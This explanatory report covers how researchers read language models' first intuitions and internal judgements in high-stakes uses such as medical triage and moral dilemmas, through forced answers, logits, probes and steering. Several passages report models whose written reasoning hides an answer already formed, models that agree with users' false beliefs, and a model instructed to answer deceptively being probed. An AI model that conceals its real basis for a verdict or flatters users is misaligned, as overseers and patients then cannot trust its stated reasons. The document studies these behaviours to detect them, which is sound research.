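# Probing the intuitions of language models, and what shapes them, in high-stakes decisions

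## What a language model's intuition is, and why it matters when stakes are high

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, then train it further to answer questions. People now ask such models things they would once have asked a doctor, a lawyer or an intelligence analyst. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, but they often already favour an answer when they start writing. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found this in a model that forecasts world events. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found it, in some cases, in models deciding whether to call on an outside software tool. In this report, *intuition* means the judgement a model has formed from the prompt alone, before it writes any reasoning. The word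 refers to a measurable state and does not imply that the model experiences anything.

### How a model produces an answer

Before the network runs, a separate program cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recomputes every list, mixing in information from other tokens. These lists are the model's *activations*. Most chat models mix in only information from earlier tokens, but in models that process text in both directions, the list for "chest" also comes to reflect whether the next word is "pain" or "freezer". *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) describes a fairly small model with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, whose layers hold 2,560 numbers for each token.

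After the last layer, the network uses the activations at the final token to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into a *probability distribution over the next token* by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, "emergency" with a score of 2 and "routine" with a score of 1, the probability of "emergency" would be e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. The software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

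One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*, and an answer of n tokens takes n of them. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as a product with one term per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes between the prompt and its final answer. The model generates it the same way it generates the answer, one token per pass. Each token in the trace becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so the trace can change the probabilities of the final answer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compare it to the notepad on which a person works through a sum.

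### One message, four things to keep apart

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes to his clinic that his chest has felt tight since breakfast, that the tightness gets worse on the stairs, and that he thinks he overdid the gardening yesterday. The clinic has instructed a model to reply "emergency" or "routine" and explain why.

A language model's intuition about a case is the probability it would give each possible answer if it had to answer right after reading the prompt, before writing anything else. For example, it might give "emergency" a probability of 0.7.

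A model's *internal judgement* is its assessment of the case as read from its activations. Researchers usually read it with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations without changing the model. An internal judgement can concern something the reply never mentions, such as how likely it is that the man has a heart problem, and a researcher can follow it token by token while the model writes. The term overlaps with "intuition", which is defined by coming before any reasoning rather than by being inside the network.

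The *verdict* is the answer the model outputs, in the form the prompt requires. The same internal judgement can lead to different verdicts. For example, if the clinic adds that its emergency department is overflowing, the model may switch its answer to "routine" even though its estimate of the risk has not changed.

The model might also give *stated reasons*, such as that tightness after a day's gardening suggests a strained muscle. The gardening may have decided the verdict, or the man's own guess that he was fine may have decided it and been left out of the explanation. The text can also lag behind the internal state it is supposed to report. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found models that kept writing without disclosing an answer that a probe could already decode with strong confidence.

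An experimenter can find out what affected the verdict by changing one feature of the input, holding the rest of the case fixed, and running it again. A feature varied in this way is called a *factor*. The man's age, his sex and his remark about the garden are all factors. Some factors, such as age, should affect the verdict, since a doctor would worry less about the same message from an 18-year-old. But if a spelling mistake shifts the verdict, something is wrong with the model or with the way the clinic uses it.

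### What the word borrows from psychology

Roitman traces the modern form of the contrast between fast and slow thinking to Wason and Evans, psychologists who gave people a logic puzzle in the 1970s. Their subjects tended to choose based on superficial features of the puzzle, then gave reasons that had not driven the choice. Stanovich and West later named the two modes System 1 (fast, automatic, hard to introspect on) and System 2 (slow, effortful, step by step), and Daniel Kahneman popularized the terms in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

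The analogy with machines is loose enough that writers apply it in opposite ways. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) classifies plain language models as System 1. Roitman calls them "System 2 machines" because they produce text one token at a time, and keeps "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes. Both descriptions fit, since the survey's applies to a single pass and Roitman's to the chain of passes.

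This suggests where the comparison fails. A person can answer immediately or think for an hour, but a network has no such choice for any one token. Hu and Franke (2024) say in *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* that a model performs the same kind of computation whatever the input. When a model has a slow mode, it runs more of the same passes with its earlier output fed back in, rather than switching to a second system.

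The answer a model favours can change within a single pass, however. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) converted the activations at every layer of 18 language models into next-token probabilities, and compared a correct answer with a tempting wrong one. For instance, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but people think of Chicago first. On such items, a mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the real capital by the end. The much smaller GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and the very large Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one. The evidence is patchy, because their measure of a mid-pass reversal did not rise as expected on logic problems or on sentences that went against gender stereotypes. Still, an intuition read from a middle layer may differ from the one that reaches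 the output.

Intuitive answers can also be good ones. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 trick problems modelled on a well-known test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer. An older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, gave the tempting answer 80% of the time. ChatGPT-4 got 88% right, even when told to answer as briefly as possible without explaining. Those models are long out of date, but the point that training can make a model's first answer quite competent has held up well enough.

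It may not have done so for a particular task. Ding and colleagues cite Kahneman and Gary Klein, who hold that human experts develop reliable intuitions when experience exposes them to useful regularities and gives them feedback. A model trained on text has processed many descriptions of chest pain, but probably far fewer that include such feedback, such as how the patient was doing a month later.

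Some researchers would object to the word "judgement". Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (May 2026) that models match human answers for reasons unlike human ones: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." In one experiment, his group had 50 people and six models rate the credibility of news sources. The models often reached similar ratings to the people, but their justifications drew on patterns of language, while the people's drew on facts and experience. This is a good reason not to assume that a model that agrees with doctors on a hundred cases will agree on the next, slightly altered one. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the models, because it relies largely on their stated reasons, which may not reflect what produced the ratings. The definitions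 above apply either way, and a hospital that uses a model to sort messages needs to know what changes the sorting, whether or not it counts as judgement.

### What makes a use high-stakes

A use of a language model is high-stakes when errors can be severe, much worse in one direction than the other, or impossible to undo. In the chest-pain case, a man having a heart attack may die if he is told to book a routine appointment, while a man with a strained muscle loses only an evening if he is sent to the emergency department. The stakes are also higher when the law places duties on whoever makes the decision, or when the people affected cannot check the answer.

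A current American programme has most of these features. In *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme for people over 65, announced WISeR, a six-year pilot starting on January 1, 2026. It requires doctors in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (2026), private contractors review the requests and can earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay. Hanson also reports that CMS invited them to use artificial intelligence and machine learning, a phrase that covers much besides language models. The rules require a human clinician to review every denial.

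Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes how Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful spinal condition, learned only at his third denial that AI had been involved. A health economist at Brown University told Knowles that the systems are "a complete black box" to researchers and the public. The extent of the harm from the pilot is less clear. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that once took about two weeks from start to finish. But Hanson notes that the warning letters CMS sent to contractors do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

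Members of the public also consult models directly, without a clinician. The Scientific American article lists medical advice and legal guidance among the things people seek from ChatGPT and similar tools, and researchers have tested one consumer product, ChatGPT Health, on decisions much like the one in the chest-pain message. Forecasting is a third case. As of July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues describe language models as practical tools for decision support in fields from geopolitics to public health. An official who acts on an epidemic forecast has to do so before anyone can check whether it was right.

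### Three measures

Three statistics come up constantly in research on these judgements. The examples below use invented numbers unless a source is named.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Suppose a model gives three emergencies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless cases scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The emergency scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score doesn't change the AUROC, because only the order counts.

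*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 messages to which a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of being an emergency, about 70 should turn out to be emergencies. Real models are often poorly calibrated. The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%. Researchers commonly summarise such gaps as the *expected calibration error*. They group predictions by stated probability, measure the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 60 messages a probability of 0.9 and 48 of them are emergencies (a gap of 0.1), and gives another 40 a probability of 0.2 and 8 of them are emergencies (no gap), the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

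Good calibration does not guarantee useful predictions. Roitman gives the example of a spam filter that assigns a probability of 0.6 to every email when 60% of emails are spam. The filter is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish spam from legitimate email, so its AUROC is 0.5.

An *odds ratio* measures how much a factor changes the odds of a verdict. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Suppose a model answers "emergency" to 80 of 100 chest-pain messages, which is odds of 80/20, or 4. The experimenter then adds a sentence to each message in which the patient says it is probably nothing, and the count falls to 60, for odds of 60/40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 1.5/4 = 0.375, although the probability of the verdict fell only by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. The change in probability also depends on the starting probability. The same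 odds ratio would lower a probability of 50% to 27%, but a probability of 99% only to about 97%. A factor can therefore have a large effect on borderline cases and almost none on obvious ones, and in triage a clinic most wants help with the borderline cases.

So a single answer of "emergency" or "routine" is not enough to establish what the model judges about the case of the man with the tight chest, or what influences that judgement.

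## Reading the first answer from the model's output

A clinic that rents a model from a provider usually cannot inspect the model's activations. It can still estimate the model's intuition about the man with the tight chest by making the model answer before reasoning, then measuring how strongly it favoured that answer over the alternative.

### Forcing an answer

Models often reason in their replies even when asked for the answer alone. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with their reasoning mode off or at its minimum, and had another model check each reply for a visible step of inference. Such a step appeared in about 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and nearly all replies to open-ended questions. Adding an instruction to answer without any reasoning cut these rates to 0.1%, 5% and 62%.

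*Forced answering* does not rely on the model's cooperation. The experimenter writes the start of the model's reply, which is known as prefilling, and the model continues from there. Sarfati and colleagues prefilled their forecasting model's reply with an empty reasoning block, made up of these pieces in order:

- a marker that opens the reasoning
- a blank line
- a marker that closes the reasoning
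- a tag that opens the answer

The model's next token is then the start of its answer. On about two-thirds of the main test questions, this answer matched the one the model reached after reasoning.

Some researchers put a dummy sentence in the thinking block instead of leaving it blank. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) introduced this method as "NoThinking", and the template in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) uses the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." But that template also includes an instruction to reason step by step, so the model can still reason after the block closes. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that models sometimes reason anyway under such prompts.

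A safer way to read a model's intuition is to start the answer for it and leave little room for anything else. The forced baseline in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) opens an answer box and allows at most 16 tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, *Reasoning Theater* injected the start of an answer field and allowed one token.

Prefilling can also damage the answer. When Lei and colleagues tested four models this way, average accuracy fell from 84% to 75% on yes/no questions, from 78% to 60% on multiple-choice questions, and from 84% to 33% on open-ended mathematics problems. Part of the loss on the mathematics problems is probably due to answering without working. But the models also sometimes reasoned inside the answer box, left it empty, or corrected themselves afterwards. So a wrong forced answer may reflect a poor intuition or may just be a garbled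 reply.

A model is more likely to give a bare answer when the question offers fixed options. The same researchers rewrote one set of mathematics questions in three forms and gave them to Qwen3-32B with reasoning off and no prefill. The model gave a bare answer 62.5% of the time in yes/no form, 10.5% in multiple-choice form and never in open-ended form. "Emergency or routine?" is therefore a better test question than "What should this man do?"

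### From scores to a probability

Suppose the clinic's prompt offers "A" for emergency and "B" for routine, and the prefill stops just before the letter. The network's scores for the next token, called *logits*, are 5.0 for "A" and 4.2 for "B" (invented numbers). The softmax divides both by the same total, which cancels when we compare them:

p(A) / p(B) = e^5.0 / e^4.2 = e^0.8 ≈ 2.23

p(A, given A or B) = 2.23 / (2.23 + 1) ≈ 0.69

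The figure of 0.69 depends only on the difference between the two logits, so it leaves out every other token in the vocabulary. "A" might have a probability of 0.40 and "B" 0.18, with the remaining 0.42 on tokens that begin a refusal or a sentence like "The patient should". A researcher who reports 0.69 should also report that the two letters had a combined probability of only 0.58.

For answers longer than one token, Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable answers after the empty block, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and computed the *entropy*, H = −Σ p ln p. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. It gives some indication of how far to trust the forced answer, which was right 54% of the time in the third of questions with the lowest entropy, 35% in the middle third and 9% in the highest third.

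When a provider does not supply probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by running the same prompt many times in fresh conversations and counting the answers. These estimates are less precise than supplied probabilities. If the true probability of "emergency" is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10)) and about 0.05 with a hundred.

The sampling software also divides every logit by a setting called *temperature* before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. At 0.6, the logit difference of 0.8 in the example becomes 1.33 and the probability of 0.69 becomes 0.79, so sampling at a temperature below 1 makes the model's preference look stronger than it is.

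Sampling and logits agree well at the right temperature. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) compared them on two models with downloadable weights. The samples matched the logits almost exactly for one model, and for the other they looked as if the temperature had been 0.9 instead of 1. Sarfati and colleagues also got nearly the same distribution from one forward pass as from repeated forced answers (correlation 0.982), and the single pass turned up plausible answers that 50 samples had missed.

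A fourth method is to ask the model for a number, such as the chance from 0 to 100 that the man needs urgent care. A rating can show a mild leaning that a forced choice would miss. But the number is still a verdict that the model writes out, and it may be poorly calibrated, as the forecasting model's stated confidence was.

### Why one wording is not enough

A model's answer can depend on how the question lists the options, even when the meaning stays the same. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to handle this and tried it on 28 models and 1,367 moral scenarios.

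They start by adding up the probability of every reply that means the same thing. "A", "I would choose option A" and the action written out in full all count towards one action:

p(action | question) = Σ p(reply | question), over all replies that express the action

Next they average over six equally weighted forms of the question, made by using three templates with each pair of actions in both orders. Shi and Scherrer (2024) print the templates in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*. In one, the model has to answer with a letter. In another, it has to repeat its chosen action, and in the third, it has to say yes or no to whether it would prefer the first action over the second.

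They then report two more quantities. Entropy measures, in bits, how undecided the model is. An even split between two actions gives 1, and an 80/20 split gives about 0.72. *Consistency* is 1 minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of distance) between the answers to each form and the six-form average.

Two invented models show why both measures are needed. The first gives "emergency" a probability of 0.5 in all six forms. The second gives it 0.9 in three forms and 0.1 in the other three, so its average is also 0.5. The first model has an entropy of 1 within each form and a consistency of 1, which means it is undecided in every form. The second has an entropy of 0.47 within each form and a consistency of 0.47, which means it favors one answer fairly strongly in each form, but the favored answer changes with the form.

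Real models behaved like the second one. In scenarios where human annotators clearly preferred one action, most models chose that action too. Three small OpenAI models, however, were confident within each form but changed their answers with the template and the order of the options. Those models are obsolete, but the calculation works for any model. Its weakness is that the researcher picks the forms and their weights, and averaging cancels only the biases that the chosen forms balance.

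### A moral preference that came from the labels

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) shows what can go wrong without that balance. Oh and Demberg reran a study by Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto had asked models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" and used their choices to infer preferences, such as a preference for sparing the young over the old.

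With the original setup, Oh and Demberg got almost the same results for LLaMa2-7B-chat. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" but kept the scenarios the same, the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

Much of this comes from the software that generated the scenarios, which made Case 1 the option favouring pets in 6,278 scenarios and the option favouring humans in 2,039. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer pets.

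Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested four open models again. Changing the labels still changed 53% of LLaMa2-7B-chat's answers, 38% of Mistral-7B's, 36% of LLaMa3-8B's and 20% of LLaMa3.1-70B's. Answers chosen by coin flip would change 50% of the time. Oh and Demberg conclude that such models cannot reliably make these moral judgements. That seems right for the smallest models but is less clear for the largest, which kept 80% of its answers under new labels, although swapping the two "Case" labels changed 37% of them. The models were also accurate under varied prompts when a scenario posed no real dilemma, so the format seems to matter most when the scenario gives the model little other basis for choosing. Researchers have also found format effects in medical triage and legal interpretation.

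### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

Huang investigated which part of the format is responsible, using 20 established moral dilemmas and ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models ran in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, for 1.35 million trials in all. The main analysis uses 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused the other two.

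In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good. The models answered yes or no to "Do you APPROVE" of that action and, separately, to "Do you OPPOSE" it. A model that judges the action consistently should give opposite answers. One that answers "no" to both may be biased towards the word "no", towards whichever option comes last, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes.

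Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" endorses it. Then:

view = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

A model that answers "yes" to "approve" 30% of the time and "yes" to "oppose" 20% of the time has p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.8. Its view is 0.1, close to neutral, and its pull is −0.5, strongly towards "no".

Huang measured this pull with "yes" first and again with "no" first to separate the effect of the word from that of its position. The word's pull stays the same when the order changes, so it equals half the sum of the two results, and the position's pull is half their difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, the pull was −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first, which gives −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position on a scale that ends at −1.

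Measuring a tendency to affirm or reject takes another step, because in a yes/no question affirming something and writing "yes" are the same act. Huang therefore replaced the words with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and independently varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order. Averaging over all eight combinations isolates the model's tendency toward the verdict itself.

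This was about zero for Sonnet 4.5 but +0.42 for GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, a strong tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna's pull in the ordinary yes/no test was only −0.08, so it would have passed a standard check that flips the question.

"Approve" and "oppose" may not be exact opposites, so Huang repeated the test, rewriting the whole question instead of changing one verb. Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, and a bias of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. Luna showed some response bias in both tests, but the kind of bias depended on the wording, so it would be a mistake to treat +0.42 as a fixed trait of the model.

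Huang used numerical ratings as a reference point. Each model rated the action and its alternative in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording, and the average difference gave a score θ from −1 to +1. The typical spread across equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21, much smaller than the largest yes/no biases. A simple formula then links ratings to forced choices:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

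Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), m is the push from the format, and s is how gradually the model switches from one answer to the other. With invented values of m = 0.4 and s = 0.3, a model at θ = 0 gives 0.79 and 0.21, so the format decides the answer. At θ = 0.9 it gives 0.99 and 0.84, and the same push has little effect. A low bias score on easy cases therefore does not show that a model is robust, so a clinic should test it on cases that could go either way.

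Reasoning reduced the pull in some cases but not others. With up to 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's overall pull shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, the maximum reasoning setting nearly removed the pull of position but left the pull of the word. Luna's overall pull stayed flat as its reasoning setting rose, while its attachment to the verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Even with reasoning requested at the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls.

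Huang also dropped the answer options. Models stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models classified them. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the median correlation between the results and the ratings was 0.87. This is a good way to measure a verdict without a label or a "yes" affecting the result. It is less suited to measuring an intuition, because a model writing freely can reason before it answers.

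### What the output leaves out

Whether a researcher can read token probabilities depends on the provider. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues could not get them for GPT-4 or Claude v1.3, so they sampled five or ten answers per form. That is usually enough to find a model's most common answer, but not rare ones. If a model calls a heart attack "routine" 1% of the time, ten samples will miss that answer about nine times out of ten. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 samples with no such answer.

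Partial access to a model's output also leaves gaps. *Reasoning Theater* recorded an answer letter's score only when the letter was among the 20 most likely tokens. Lei and colleagues ran their prefill test on three Qwen models and DeepSeek, but not on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash.

A hosted model can also change while keeping the same name. Between June and August 2026, one measure of order bias in Sonnet 4.6 shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, while a related measure stayed at −0.273. Huang could not tell what had changed on the provider's side and recommends recording the date of each test and repeating some of the questions later.

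Even with full access to the logits, a probability of 0.69 for "emergency" does not mean the model estimates the man's risk of a heart attack at 69%. One model might estimate the risk at 10% and lean towards "emergency" because a missed heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Another might estimate it at 60% and treat the two errors as equally bad. Both could give the same forced answer with the same probability, so we couldn't distinguish them from that output alone.

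## Reading the judgement from internal activations

A clinic that runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) can examine the model's internal activations as well as its output. If the activations carry an estimate of the risk to the man with the tight chest, the clinic could use a probe to distinguish two models that give the same forced answer for different reasons. Building a probe is easy, but it is much harder to show that the probe has found the model's own assessment of the man rather than something correlated with it.

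### Building a probe

The clinic first picks a layer and a token, say the middle layer and the last token of the prompt. It runs a few hundred old messages through the model and saves the activations at that layer and token, which gives one list of numbers, x, for each message.

Next it labels the messages, and the choice of labels determines what the probe learns. With doctors' labels, the probe learns to predict whether the patient was in danger, but with the model's own verdicts as labels, it learns to predict the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

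The clinic then fits a *direction*, a list of numbers as long as x. The simplest method subtracts the average activations of the routine messages (μ⁻) from those of the emergencies (μ⁺), and scores any message by multiplying matching entries and adding up:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

score(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

The main alternative is logistic regression, which turns a similar sum into a probability:

p(emergency | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

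Software adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't overfit the training cases. Both methods give a *linear* probe, because the score is a weighted sum of the activations.

Finally, the clinic scores messages it did not use to fit the probe and computes the AUROC. Two wordings of the same message have to go on the same side of the split, or the probe can score well by recognising the message.

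An invented network with only two activations per token can illustrate the whole procedure. Three emergencies have activations (3, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2), which average (3, 2). Three routine messages have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), which average (1, 0). The direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 2) − (1, 0) = (2, 2). The emergencies score 8, 10 and 12 along it, and the routine messages all score 2. The man with the tight chest is at (2, 2) and scores 8. The probe classifies his case as an emergency because 8 is above 6, the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

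### Which tokens and which layer

A message has many tokens, and the last one may not hold everything relevant. *Mean pooling* averages the activations over all N tokens before scoring:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

*Attention pooling* learns which tokens to count:

αᵢ = e^(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·xⱼ)

score = Σᵢ αᵢ (v · xᵢ)

Training determines both q, which sets the weight α of each token, and v, which takes the place of θ. Suppose a message has three tokens that score 0, 0 and 9. Mean pooling gives 3, while attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 7.2. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) extends the formula by first passing the activations through a small extra network, then adding up the results from several q and v pairs.

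Whether a probe should read every token or only the last depends on where in the text the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared both approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In detecting high-stakes situations in real conversations, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.774 with mean pooling, which averages activations across tokens, and 0.687 with the last token alone, presumably because the stakes depend on the whole situation. An earlier comparison on a larger model, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), also favoured probes that use every token. Last-token probes did better at detecting sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, because those replies followed a template and differed mostly in the final word.

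Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer by testing all 32 on the training data. Deception was easiest to detect at layer 12, sycophancy at layer 19 and high stakes at layer 20. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to compute. The order of the three properties fits this explanation, but three properties in one model are weak evidence for it.

### Decodable does not mean used

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to reach its verdict. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), for instance, probes on Qwen3 14B could often recover which category a concept belonged to, but editing the activations along the directions the probes used had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

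In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. A logistic-regression probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. In its written replies, the model flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases (45%). Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

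The gap is probably real but smaller than that figure, which subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, a different quantity. A better program for classifying the replies also raised the detection rate to 73%. The way the cases were collected may have helped the probe too. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. A probe that recognised only whether a doctor had invented the text would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe did better, but it already reached 0.954 at layer 3 of 28, before the network had done much processing, so I would not treat 0.982 as a measure of the quality of the model's medical assessment.

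Several controls can catch this kind of problem. The easiest is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe, whose AUROC on new cases should then fall to about 0.5. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a variant that gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe that still does well must be memorising words. The probe's *selectivity* is the gap between its performance on the real task and on the random one.

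Shuffling the labels doesn't help if the real labels correlate with something superficial, as they did in the Medicaid cases. For that, the clinic needs a text-only baseline, such as a classifier trained only on word counts. If word counts predict the label as well as the activations do, the probe's score is weak evidence about the model.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used probes that identified which of three kinds of reasoning a question called for with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed whatever could be predicted from the question's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The title is slightly too strong, because each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so removing the effect of the source necessarily removed the kind of reasoning too. The study does establish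 that a perfect score on such data could reflect either the task format or the kind of reasoning.

Many probes do badly on data that differs from their training data. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. When the model played characters with a reason to lie, the best score was 0.706. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that directions for "true" change with the layer, the kind of task and the instructions, and that they can perform no better than chance when checking a statement requires counting more than two items in a list. A probe fitted on textbook cases of chest pain therefore needs testing on real patient messages.

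### Steering as a causal test

To find out whether a direction matters to the model, researchers change the activations and watch the output. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x ← x + aθ

If the direction is the difference of means, setting a = 1 moves the average routine message exactly onto the average emergency. In the toy network, (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2). If the model now answers "emergency" more often, and random directions of the same length don't have this effect, the direction can influence the verdict.

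The outcome depends on which output the researcher measures. Bajwa and Poesio asked the model whether a conversation was high-stakes and recorded D, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". They expressed the effect of steering as a share of the natural gap:

effect = (D_steered − D_low) / (D_high − D_low)

If D is −0.6 for low-stakes conversations, 0.4 for high-stakes ones and −0.1 for steered low-stakes ones (invented values), the effect is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. On real conversations, the difference-of-means direction at a = 2 had an effect of 1.34, so the model classified steered low-stakes conversations as high-stakes even more strongly than real high-stakes ones. But steering hardly changed how the model behaved in a conversation. When the model wrote the next reply itself, a second model's rating of how high-stakes the reply was rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale of 1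 to 10.

Logistic regression detected high stakes slightly better than the difference of means (0.774 against 0.737), but steering with it at the same strength had a smaller effect (0.32). Steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, well before the layer where detection peaked.

Removing a direction from a model's activations tests whether the model depends on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. A truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction at the probed layer changed 18% of the model's answers, while removing random components of the activations changed less than 1%. This suggests that the model used the direction, but most of its answers stayed the same without it.

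Tiwari and colleagues also broke the activations into 16,384 simpler components. Of the 16 that aligned most closely with the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the answer was most sensitive. Deleting 16 components that ranked high on both lists changed 12% of answers, compared with 7% for deleting the 16 closest to the probe. This result comes from one probe at one layer of one model, but it shows why inspecting a probe's weights is a poor way to learn what influenced the model's answer.

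Basu and colleagues tried to correct the triage errors by steering. They computed the direction from hazards the model had missed to hazards it had caught, and added it to the model's activations as it wrote its reply. At standard strength, this corrected 5 of 79 missed hazards but lost 5 of 65 correct detections. A random direction corrected 7 and lost 7. At ten times the strength, steering corrected 19 and lost 4, although they did not finish the random comparison at that setting. The steering direction only partly overlapped with the hazard probe's direction, so these results are only indirect evidence about the probe.

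### Separating the judgement from the verdict

If the model answers "yes" to both "Is this an emergency?" and "Is this routine?", it may have changed its assessment of the man between the two questions, or it may have kept the same assessment and given one answer that contradicts it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*.

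Jang and colleagues ran their main experiments on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model answered questions from four standard tests of mathematics and knowledge, then judged whether its own answer was correct. The researchers excluded pairs of model and test with too few wrong answers, which left 14 pairs. They fitted a difference-of-means probe to the last layer's activations just before the verdict, labelling each answer by whether it was actually correct.

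The probe seems to pick up something about judging. Its AUROC was 0.741 when it was fitted at the end of the proposed answer, before any question about correctness. This rose to 0.812 when it was fitted after the question, and to 0.818 just before the verdict. The score rose in all 14 pairs.

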